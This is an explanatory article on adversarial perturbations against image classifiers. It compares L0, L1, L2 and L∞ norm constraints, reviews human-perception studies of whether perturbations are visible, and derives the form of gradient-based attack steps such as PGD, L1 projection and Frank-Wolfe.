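# What people see in adversarial perturbations under different norm constraints

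## Images, perturbations and norm balls

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels of an image, computed to alter an image classifier's answer while staying within a fixed size limit. The classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Christian Szegedy and his co-authors first reported the effect in 2013. They made small changes to images that a good network had classified correctly, and the network got the new versions wrong even though they looked the same as the originals. The size limit is a mathematical bound on the change and doesn't measure what people see, so finding that out takes experiments with people.

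### An image as a list of numbers

A digital colour image stores three values for each pixel, one for red, one for green and one for blue. With the usual 8 bits per value, these run from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them between 0 and 1. An image is then a vector x of d numbers, where d is height times width for a grey image and three times that for a colour one. The smallest step between values in the 8-bit format is 1/255, or about 0.004. A perturbation δ is another vector of the same length, and the perturbed image is x + δ. The perturbed image's values must also stay between 0 and 1, so a white pixel can only get darker.

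For each image, the network outputs a probability for every class and predicts the most probable one. The loss measures how wrong the output is. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Cross-entropy is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient is a list of d numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

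An untargeted perturbation increases the loss for the correct class and succeeds if the network predicts any other class. A targeted perturbation pushes the network to predict one chosen class, for example, to classify a cat as a dog.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool a classifier. It starts from the simplest classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε·m·d, where m is the average size of the weights and d is the number of values. A photograph has a great many values, so the sum can change a lot even though no single value moves by more than ε. The paper argues that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same thing to happen in them.

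### Four measures of size

A norm turns a vector into a single non-negative number, its size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for the L_p family:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

Four members of the family matter here. The table illustrates them using a grey picture of four pixels and the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), which brightens one pixel, darkens another and leaves two unchanged. The last column adds a second perturbation for comparison.

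| Norm | What it measures | (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed pixels | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| L2 | Euclidean length: the square root of the summed squares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Under L2 the two changes are equally large. Under L0 and L1 the first is smaller, and under L∞ the second is. (L0 and L∞ are limiting cases of the formula. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under L0 if any of its three values differs.)

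The radius, ε, is the largest norm that a perturbation may have. All the images within that distance of x make up the norm ball around x. The ball is round only under L2. For an image with two pixels, the L2 ball is a disc, the L∞ ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes, and the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner. In d dimensions, the L∞ ball is a cube with 2^d corners, and at each corner every value has changed by ε.

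### Three datasets and their usual radii

Most of the research uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds grey images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels (d = 784), and nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures at 32 by 32 pixels (d = 3,072) in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly take them at 224 by 224 pixels (d = 150,528).

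The radii are conventional. RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their resistance to perturbations, uses L∞ 8/255 and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and L∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. On MNIST, an L∞ radius of 0.3 is common. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the literature chose such thresholds so that the true label "should stay the same" for every image inside the ball. This is a claim about human observers, and the benchmark adopts it from earlier papers along with the radii.

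### Why 0.5 can be less than 8/255

Written as a decimal, 8/255 is 0.031. An L2 radius of 0.5 looks sixteen times as generous, and it is in fact the tighter limit in most respects. The reason lies in an inequality that holds for every vector of d numbers:

L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ √d · L∞

The right-hand side is the L2 length of a perturbation that changes all d values by exactly r. The squares add up to d·r², and the square root of that is r√d. Such a perturbation lies at a corner of the L∞ ball, which is as far from the center as the ball reaches.

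| Dataset | d | √d | L∞ radius | L2 length at a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 reaches more than three times as far in L2 distance as the L2 ball of radius 0.5. But it does not contain the L2 ball, which allows a single value to change by 0.5, while the L∞ ball limits each change to 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the CIFAR-10 networks RobustBench ranks under L2 0.5 keep an average accuracy of 76.4% under attack, compared with 53.4% for those it ranks under L∞ 8/255. This difference is consistent with the L∞ ball's greater reach, but the two lists contain different networks, so it is only a rough guide to the difficulty of the two tasks.

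Dividing an L2 length by √d gives the root-mean-square change per value, which is the size of the change if it were spread evenly. A length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 comes to about 2.3/255. A length of 30 on ImageNet, which is important in experiments with people, comes to about 20/255. The same L2 norm can describe a faint change everywhere or a glaring white square. Since 30² is 900, a perturbation of length 30 can also change 900 values from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn 300 black pixels white, a solid patch of about 17 by 17 in a 224 by 224 image.

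How large an L2 radius of 30 is also depends on the dataset. The greatest possible L2 distance between two images is √d, the distance from all black to all white. On MNIST this is 28, so a ball of radius 30 around any image contains every possible image. On ImageNet it is 388, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, give a typical distance between two photographs of about 130. They also estimated that random perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 30 leave people's labels stable.

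Papers often round these conversions. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, treat an L∞ radius of 3/255 on ImageNet-sized images as equivalent to an L2 radius of 5. The exact L2 distance from the center of the L∞ cube to a corner is 4.56. The difference doesn't matter for their purposes, but the two radii are "equivalent" only at the cube's corners.

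That choice of equivalence can bias a comparison between norms. In a 2015 presentation, Ian Goodfellow compared two balls on MNIST. An L2 ball of radius 3.96 is large enough to contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7. Dividing 3.96 by √d = 28 gives an L∞ radius of 0.14, and the L∞ ball of that radius excludes such class changes, which seems to favor L∞. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, called the comparison unfair to L2. By the inequality above, this L∞ ball lies inside the L2 ball, and in high dimensions it fills a vanishing share of the L2 ball's volume. One would therefore expect to find class changes in the larger ball and not in the smaller one, whichever norm was better. They proposed comparing balls of equal volume instead. For large d, an L∞ ball of radius r has the same volume as an L2 ball of radius about 0.48·r√d,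 which is roughly 1.9 in this example rather than 3.96.

*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves, however, that L2 and L∞ balls of the same volume hardly overlap when d is large. For CIFAR-sized images, the shared fraction is at most 10^−578. If a point is chosen at random in the L∞ ball, each value is uniform between −r and r. The average square of a value is r²/3, so the vector's length is very close to r√(d/3), or 0.58·r√d. The L2 ball of equal volume has a radius of only 0.48·r√d, so nearly every point of the L∞ ball lies outside it.

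Volume is a poor guide to where networks fail. In the experiments of *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019), most of the L1 ball lay inside the L∞ ball, but L1 attacks found no adversarial images inside the L∞ ball, and L∞ attacks found none inside the L1 ball. For L2 and L∞, the result depended on the dataset, and on MNIST the adversarial images from L2 attacks did fall inside the L∞ ball. No single conversion between norms therefore works for every purpose, and a radius is meaningful only when reported with its norm and dataset.

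### Ordinary and robust networks

An ordinary network is one that has seen only unaltered images in training. A robust network is one whose training aims to keep its answer the same throughout a norm ball. The usual method is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

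Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. The inner part looks for the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the loss is low even in this worst case. In practice, for each batch of training images, the program first takes several steps up the gradient with respect to the pixels while staying inside the ball (7 steps for CIFAR-10 in the 2017 work, 40 for MNIST). It then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels. This trains the network to assign the original class to every image in the ball, whether or not a person would agree.

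Adversarial perturbations can greatly reduce accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network that classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but 6.4% after a one-step attack at radius 0.3. Their robust network still classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack they tried with full access to the network. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly. The robust network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under attack at radius 8/255.

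Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed as the minimum test for any new defence. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds, because the attacks may have missed a perturbation that fools the network. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 survey has a robust accuracy of 75.3% at L∞ 8/255. It classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

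### Three questions about one change

To judge whether a change is visible, a person has to compare the altered image with the original, or at least with a memory of it. For this reason, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer the word "indistinguishable" to "imperceptible". The smallest changes are plainly invisible, yet they can still be enough to fool a network. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network fail by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel.

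**Does the person still give the image the same label?** The person need not see the original to answer this. A visible change need not alter the label. Gilmer and colleagues describe somebody who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and alters the video to get past an automatic filter. The viewers see the alterations but do not mind, because it is still the same match. If two images look identical, however, nobody with time to compare them has grounds to label them differently. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, quotes an earlier group of researchers as saying that adversarial examples for humans would therefore be impossible by definition if they had to be imperceptible. Labels do change even at the customary radii. From a small study with human raters, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness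 Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated that about 10% of the CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack produced against their best network no longer fitted their recorded class.

**Does the change itself depict anything?** This question concerns δ alone, usually viewed with the contrast turned up. It may look like static, or it may contain an edge, an eye or a piece of fur. The answer does not follow from the answers to the other two questions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. They then applied the most damaging perturbation of L∞ radius 0.25, which they could calculate exactly because the model was so simple, and the error rate rose to 99%. A change of a quarter of the full range at every pixel is easy to see, but people can still read digits easily under changes of that size. Printed on its own,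 the perturbation was a pattern of light and dark in which a human observer could not readily recognise anything to do with 3s or 7s.

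## Does a small norm mean a small change to the human eye?

Research on adversarial perturbations usually treats a norm ball as a stand-in for the set of images that look the same as the original to a person. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which measured perturbations with a pixel norm. About a fifth of the 27 assumed that the norm matches human perception well without offering evidence, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no justification.

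A small norm is not necessary for similarity, because many images outside the radius also look like the original. It is not sufficient either, because images within the radius can look different from the original, and the extent of this problem depends on the radius.

### A slight shift is a large perturbation

An L_p norm of the difference between two images depends on how much the pixels at each position differ. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel switches between black and white. The L∞ norm of this change is 1 and its L2 norm is √d, the largest values possible, yet a viewer sees the same stripes as before. The effect is weaker in photographs because they are smoother, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that a one-pixel shift, which is subtle to people, is a large perturbation of most images under any L_p norm.

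*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives figures for two small images that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. A network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck, though both images still looked much like the originals. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the largest single change was at least 0.87. An L2 ball that included these images would need a radius more than thirty times the 0.5 customary for CIFAR-10. Enlarging the ball that far would not solve the problem, because people start to mislabel images at much shorter distances.

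### Equal norms, different pictures

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people in total. Each participant looked at 25 small images, chose one of ten labels for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw perturbed images that fooled a robust network but were not meant to fool people. The last group saw images with perturbations of similar norm that were meant to fool both the network and people. Nobody saw two versions of the same image, so participants could not compare a perturbed image with its original.

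For the L0 study, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible while watching the network's prediction. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average (about 35 of 784), compared with 4.90% for the automatic attack that produced the other perturbed digits. The table gives the share of participants' answers that matched the recorded class.

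| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so a score of 3% means that people saw some other digit. They were also confident, averaging 4.19. In the two CIFAR-10 studies, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many of those pictures had become hard to recognize and did not clearly show something else.

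The CIFAR-10 studies isolate the effect of how the change is arranged. A similar gradient attack produced both sets of perturbed images, which differed mainly in their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, a score that compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images. In the L2 study, the attack started from an image at distance 6 with either a high or a low SSIM. People's accuracy differed by 32 percentage points between the two sets, even though the norm was the same.

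These radii are large by current standards. An L∞ radius of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual 8/255, and an L2 radius of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. The CIFAR-10 results therefore don't show that people mislabel pictures at the radii in common use. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, but might also stop attacks from fooling the network. They also don't claim that the perturbations in earlier papers were visible, since an attack need not use all the freedom the ball allows. The objection about size applies less to the digit results. The automatic attack changed slightly more pixels to fool the network alone than the editor changed to fool both the network and people, so no L0 radius could include most of the attacks and exclude most of the edits.

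### When people first notice a change

People can notice a change long before they would relabel the picture. Sen and colleagues measured the smallest change people notice, which psychologists call the just noticeable difference. Participants looked at a 299 by 299 pixel image of a panda, a macaw or a cat. They used arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a perturbation in steps, and submitted the image once it looked just noticeably different from the original. Each animal had ten perturbations, of which two were adversarial and eight were simple patterns, such as a block in the middle or scattered dots. In four extra trials the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and the analysis kept only the 42 of 68 participants who responded at about the right moment every time.

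The simple patterns make it possible to test every norm at once. Each pattern changes s values by the same amount a, so its L_p norm is

a · s^(1/p).

Two patterns with the same s and the same a therefore have equal norms, whatever p is. But people noticed some of these patterns at a smaller a than others, so no L_p norm determined what they noticed. On the cat, the median change at which 288 red values became noticeable was 62/255 when they were scattered over the picture and 37/255 when they were around the eyes. Colour also mattered. On the panda, the median was 57.5/255 for 288 scattered red values, and 31/255 when the 288 values were the red, green and blue of 96 scattered pixels.

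People noticed a changed block of 101 by 101 pixels on the panda at a median of 6/255, but a change to the entire picture only at 9.5/255, even though changing more values should never make a pattern harder to notice. Sen and colleagues suspect that the block's edge made it easier to notice against the black and white fur.

The adversarial perturbations could be much easier to notice than smooth changes. On the macaw image, the median L2 norm at the point of noticing was 4.1 for projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small gradient steps, and 17.3 when every value moved by the same amount. Spread evenly, these norms come to about 2/255 and 8.5/255 per value.

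Three alternatives to the norms also failed: SSIM, the earth mover's distance (which here measures how much work it takes to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's), and the distance between the two images in a classifier's final hidden layer. When people could just notice a change to the macaw, the scattered red dots had moved the classifier's representation by 1.8 and the gradient attack had moved it by 13.6. The larger shift is expected because the attack searches for changes that affect a network strongly.

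The L3 norm varied less across the just noticeable images than any other measure, though it still varied considerably. With enough participants, a test for exact equality will reject any measure that is only approximately right, so ranking the measures by how much they varied is more useful than the rejections. However, this ranking is based on only three photographs.

### What an ideal distance would have to do

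Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the property that a distance would need in order to respect human labels. Let O(x) be the label that people give to an image x. A distance is aligned with O if, for every x, every x₁ with the same label as x and every x₂ with a different label,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

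In other words, all images with the same label as x are closer to x than any image with another label.

A small L2 norm does not guarantee a small visible change. Tramèr and colleagues take an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and replace the bird with a pineapple, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm leaves the picture looking unchanged. In another example, a perturbation of norm 22 turns a hermit crab into a strawberry. The norms are this low because the objects take up little of the image. If the bird and the pineapple differed by 0.3 in every colour value, a norm of 19 would be enough to change 19²/0.3², or about 4,000 values, which is a patch of roughly 37 by 37 colour pixels.

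No choice of radius solves the problem. If a network's classification stays the same throughout an L2 ball of radius 19 around the goldfinch, the network must also classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. If the radius is smaller, noise of norm 19 that makes no difference to people may still change the classification. Tramèr and colleagues also perturbed MNIST digits in ways that changed their correct labels, but robust networks still gave the original labels.

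Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance to replace L2 is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Suppose somebody has an aligned distance for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and one labelled picture from each class. They can classify a new picture by measuring its distance to each of the ten and choosing the class of the nearest. If the new picture shows a frog, the labelled frog is by definition closer than the other nine pictures, so the answer is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images of the same class and 1 between any others.

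The result depends heavily on a demanding definition, which requires a photograph of a frog on a leaf to be closer to every other picture of a frog than to the same leaf without the frog. Many people would probably say that the two pictures of the leaf look more alike. The 0-or-1 distance is also useless for judging whether a change is visible, because it is 0 between any two pictures of frogs. The proof therefore does not rule out distances that follow human labels approximately, or that only predict whether people will notice a change.

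### Distances learned from data

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) replaces the L_p norm with an approximation of this kind, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which other researchers had introduced in 2018. To compute it, a program feeds both images to a trained classifier and records the activations, or intermediate outputs, at several layers. It rescales the activations at each position to length one, adjusts for the size of each layer, and takes the Euclidean distance between the two images' activations.

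To check LPIPS against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people a photograph and a perturbed version for two seconds and asked which was the original. They collected about 37,000 answers covering 14 types of perturbation, including spatial distortions and changes of colour. The share of correct answers correlated more strongly with LPIPS distance (0.84) than with L2 distance (0.58). These correlations are based on averages over many images for each type and size of perturbation, so LPIPS may do less well on individual images.

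Adversarial training with LPIPS also protected networks against some changes that L_p training does not cover. On CIFAR-10, one network trained this way classified 51.7% of images correctly under an attack that slightly warps the picture, compared with 6.3% for a network trained on L∞ perturbations and 14.9% for one trained on L2 perturbations.

Unlike a norm, a learned distance is computed by a network that an attacker can fool. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested several learned distances on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. DreamSim, which combines three networks and was tuned on these human choices, matched people's choices 96.2% of the time. When an attacker could perturb the reference picture by up to 4/255 in L∞ norm, the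 match rate fell to 0.5%.

Croce and colleagues then applied adversarial training to CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to represent a picture and its caption similarly. Without any tuning on human choices, their best robust version agreed with people 92.3% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the ordinary version. Under attack, agreement fell to 81.9% for the robust version and 0% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training improved agreement on unperturbed images even though it usually makes networks less accurate on them.

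It is less clear that robust networks judge faint changes well. On BAPPS, a dataset of human judgements about distorted image patches, the same robust version of CLIP agreed with people 74.1% of the time, and 26.8% under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that LPIPS tracked visibility less well when they computed it with adversarially trained networks, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.70. A plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to disregard changes inside a norm ball, including those that people can see. The robust distances also depend on the norm used in training, since Croce and colleagues trained them on L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255.

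### How visible the customary radii are

The two-second test directly measured how often people picked out the original photograph under three norms. The table shows the results, with 50% expected from guessing.

| Norm | Small radius | Medium radius | Large radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2/255: 57% | 4/255: 63% | 8/255: 82% |
| L2 | 2.4: 54% | 4.7: 62% | 9.4: 82% |
| L1 | 37.5: 61% | 75: 71% | 300: 80% |

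If people guess whenever they see no difference, a score of 63% means they saw a difference in 26% of the pairs, and 82% means they saw one in 64%. So at 4/255, the usual L∞ radius for ImageNet, most perturbations would go unnoticed in a quick look, but at 8/255 most would be noticed. Laidlaw and colleagues made these perturbations against adversarially trained networks, so the percentages may not hold for perturbations made against ordinary networks.

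Whether people can distinguish two images also depends on how long they look and how motivated they are to find differences, as Gilmer and colleagues note. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, people could take their time and go back to the original. The median participant noticed a one-step gradient attack on the panda when the average change per value was about 4/255.

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, needed thresholds for pictures of the bubbles that voters fill in on paper ballots. Six election security experts examined printed examples, made from greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels, and settled by majority vote on the largest imperceptible size for each norm:

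| Norm | Experts' threshold | Next larger size tested |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| L2 | 2 | 3 |
| L1 | 20 | 200 |
| L0 | 1 pixel | 10 pixels |

The gaps between sizes are wide, so the real limits could be much higher. The L1 threshold especially looks too strict for changes spread over many pixels. A change of 16/255 at all 2,000 pixels is within the L∞ threshold but has an L1 norm of about 125.

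### Attackers who do not need to hide

Visibility matters for security only if attackers have to avoid it. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make changes people could not see, and found no compelling example. A subtle change often helps because the attacker can deny it more easily or keep using it for longer, but a more obvious one may still work.

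Spammers design images from scratch to get advertisements past a filter, so there is no original to compare them with. A thief trying to get past a stolen phone's face recognition can put anything in front of the camera. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

Ballot tampering comes closer to requiring an invisible change, because voters look at the ballot before they mark it. But they have no clean copy of the bubble to compare with the printed one, so the attacker only has to keep the ballot from looking suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues class this as a separate and weaker constraint.

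## How each norm shapes a perturbation

The norm strongly influences the arrangement of a perturbation, which affects how easily people notice it. Changing one value by 0.4 adds as much to the L1 norm as changing four values by 0.1 each, and as much to the squared L2 norm as changing sixteen values by 0.1 each. Under L∞, once one value has changed by 0.4, all the others can change by up to 0.4 without increasing the norm. An attack that maximizes its effect within a given radius will therefore tend to concentrate its changes under L1 and spread them out under L∞.

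### The most damaging small step

Close to an image x, the loss is almost linear in the perturbation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d

Here w is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The best perturbation δ maximizes the sum of the products w_iδ_i while keeping ‖δ‖_p within the radius ε. Each δ_i must have the same sign as w_i, because the opposite sign would lower the loss. The remaining choice is how much to change each value.

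For finite p, the radius limits the sum |δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p to ε^p. Increasing |δ_i| by a tiny amount h raises the loss by |w_i|·h and adds p·|δ_i|^(p−1)·h to this sum. If one value had a better ratio of gain to cost than another, shifting some of the change towards it would raise the loss further. At the best perturbation, the ratio |w_i| / |δ_i|^(p−1) must therefore be the same for all values. For p above 1, this means that

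|δ_i| is proportional to |w_i|^(1/(p−1)).

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, derive the same rule from Hölder's inequality, along with the factor that makes the norm exactly ε. For an attack that raises the loss, the full formula is

δ_i = ε · sign(w_i) · |w_i|^(1/(p−1)) / (|w₁|^(p/(p−1)) + … + |w_d|^(p/(p−1)))^(1/p).

The exponent 1/(p−1) controls the shape of the perturbation. As p grows towards infinity, the exponent falls to 0, and every value with a nonzero gradient changes by the full ε. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the perturbation is a scaled copy of the gradient. At p = 1.5 it is 2, which squares the gradient's entries and exaggerates the differences between them. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit. At p = 1, moving a value further adds the same amount to the norm however far it has already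 moved, so the whole change goes to the value with the largest gradient.

The table shows this for a picture with four values when the gradient w is (4, 2, 1, −1) and the radius is 1. The limits on pixel values are left out for now.

| Norm | Best perturbation | First value's share of the total change | Rise in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 25% | 8 |
| L2 | (0.85, 0.43, 0.21, −0.21) | 50% | 4.69 |
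| L1.5 | (0.91, 0.23, 0.06, −0.06) | 73% | 4.20 |
| L1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 100% | 4 |

An L∞ ball of radius 1 contains the other three balls, so the last column does not show that L∞ attacks are better. The shares are more informative. They change quickly near p = 1. At p = 1.1, the exponent is 10 and the first value already receives 99.9% of the change.

The norm determines only how strongly differences in the gradient appear in the perturbation. In a photograph of a dog against the sky, the gradient may be a tenth as large in the sky as on the dog. A single L∞ step changes both equally, an L2 step changes the sky a tenth as much as the dog, and an L1.5 step changes it a hundredth as much. Whether the gradient contains anything recognizable depends on the network.

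### Many small steps

The linear approximation gets worse further from the original image, so strong attacks recompute the gradient many times. The usual method is projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives its update under L∞ as

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) ).

The attack starts at the original image or at a random point in the ball. It computes the gradient ∇L there and takes a step of size α in the best direction for the norm, which under L∞ is the sign of the gradient. If the step leaves the ball, the projection Π replaces the result with the nearest point inside. The attack then repeats from the new point. Chen and colleagues note that the name "projected gradient descent" is slightly inaccurate, because the textbook method follows the gradient itself and not its sign.

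"Nearest" means nearest in Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the ball. The rules for the three common balls are simple, but they affect the perturbation quite differently. Suppose a step has produced the perturbation (0.15, 0.12, 0.04, −0.03) and the radius is 0.1.

| Ball | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | clip each change to between −ε and ε | (0.10, 0.10, 0.04, −0.03) |
| L2 | multiply every change by ε/‖δ‖₂ | (0.076, 0.060, 0.020, −0.015) |
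| L1 | move each change towards 0 by λ, stopping at 0 | (0.065, 0.035, 0, 0) |

Clipping evens out the large changes and leaves the small ones alone. Rescaling makes the whole pattern fainter. Soft-thresholding, the L1 rule, shrinks every change by an amount λ and removes changes smaller than λ. The value of λ is set so that the absolute values of the remaining changes add up to ε, and here it is 0.085. L1 perturbations can therefore leave many values unchanged, which rarely happens under L2.

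Repeating the best L1 step works poorly, however, because each step changes only one value. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also describes how an attack can get stuck when the chosen value reaches black or white but still has the largest gradient, so the attack keeps selecting a value it can't push any further. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) introduced SLIDE, a faster attack that changes many of the values with the largest gradients in each step. SLIDE did far better than the one-value step on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

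In practice, L1 perturbations are less concentrated than the formula suggests. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) points to successful L1 perturbations that are not sparse at all and that the SLIDE attack could not find. An L1 radius makes it efficient to change few values but does not require it.

### Why the pixel limits matter most near p = 1

At an L∞ radius of 8/255, the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values matter only for values within 8/255 of either limit. L1 radii are much larger, usually 12 on CIFAR-10. The formula would change a single value by 12, but a value can change by at most 1.

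Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, worked out the best step for an attack that must stay within both an ℓ1 radius and the pixel range of 0 to 1. The attack pushes the pixel value with the largest gradient all the way to 0 or 1, then does the same to the value with the next largest gradient, and continues until it has used up the radius.

Suppose the picture with gradient (4, 2, 1, −1) has the values (0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5). The first value can rise by only 0.3 before reaching 1. With an L1 radius of 1, the attack applies the other 0.7 to the second value, so the best step is (0.3, 0.7, 0, 0). The largest change is no longer to the value with the largest gradient. Computing (1, 0, 0, 0) and clipping it afterwards would give (0.3, 0, 0, 0), which raises the linearised loss by 1.2, compared with 2.6 for the best step.

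Croce and Hein calculated that, for a CIFAR-sized image with random pixel values, the best step at radius 12 changes about 24.7 values on average, which is under 1% of the image's 3,072 values. A rough estimate gives a similar number, since a random value has on average 0.5 of room in either direction, and 12 divided by 0.5 is 24.

The same problem affects the projection. Earlier L1 attacks projected onto the ball first and then clipped the image to the valid range, which made the perturbation smaller than the radius allowed and left parts of the permitted set hard to reach. The exact projection soft-thresholds and clips together, choosing the threshold λ so that the perturbation uses the full radius whenever possible. Croce and Hein showed that it takes about as long to compute as the ordinary L1 projection, and it made nearly all the attacks they tested stronger.

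They also designed an attack, L1-APGD, that changes a fifth of all values in each step at first and fewer as it goes on. By the end, each step changed roughly 24 values at radius 12, in line with the theory. The stronger attack showed that earlier tests had overestimated how well networks resist L1 perturbations.

### Reaching p = 1.5 without a projection

For norms between L1 and L2, there is no similarly convenient projection. The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, avoids the need for one by never leaving the ball. At each step it does three things:

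1. It computes the gradient at the current image.
2. It finds the point s in the ball that most raises the linearised loss, using the formula derived above.
3. It moves part of the way towards s, so that the new image is (1 − γ)·x_t + γ·s for some γ between 0 and 1.

A norm ball with p of at least 1 is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the new image is always inside the ball. Finding s takes little computation, which according to *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021) grows only in proportion to the number of values.

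Frank-Wolfe also shrinks earlier changes, because each step multiplies the existing perturbation by 1 − γ. Chen and colleagues adopted it for this reason, after observing that projected gradient descent tends to finish on or near the edge of the ball. Their L∞ version produced smaller perturbations than the attacks they compared it with on MNIST and ImageNet.

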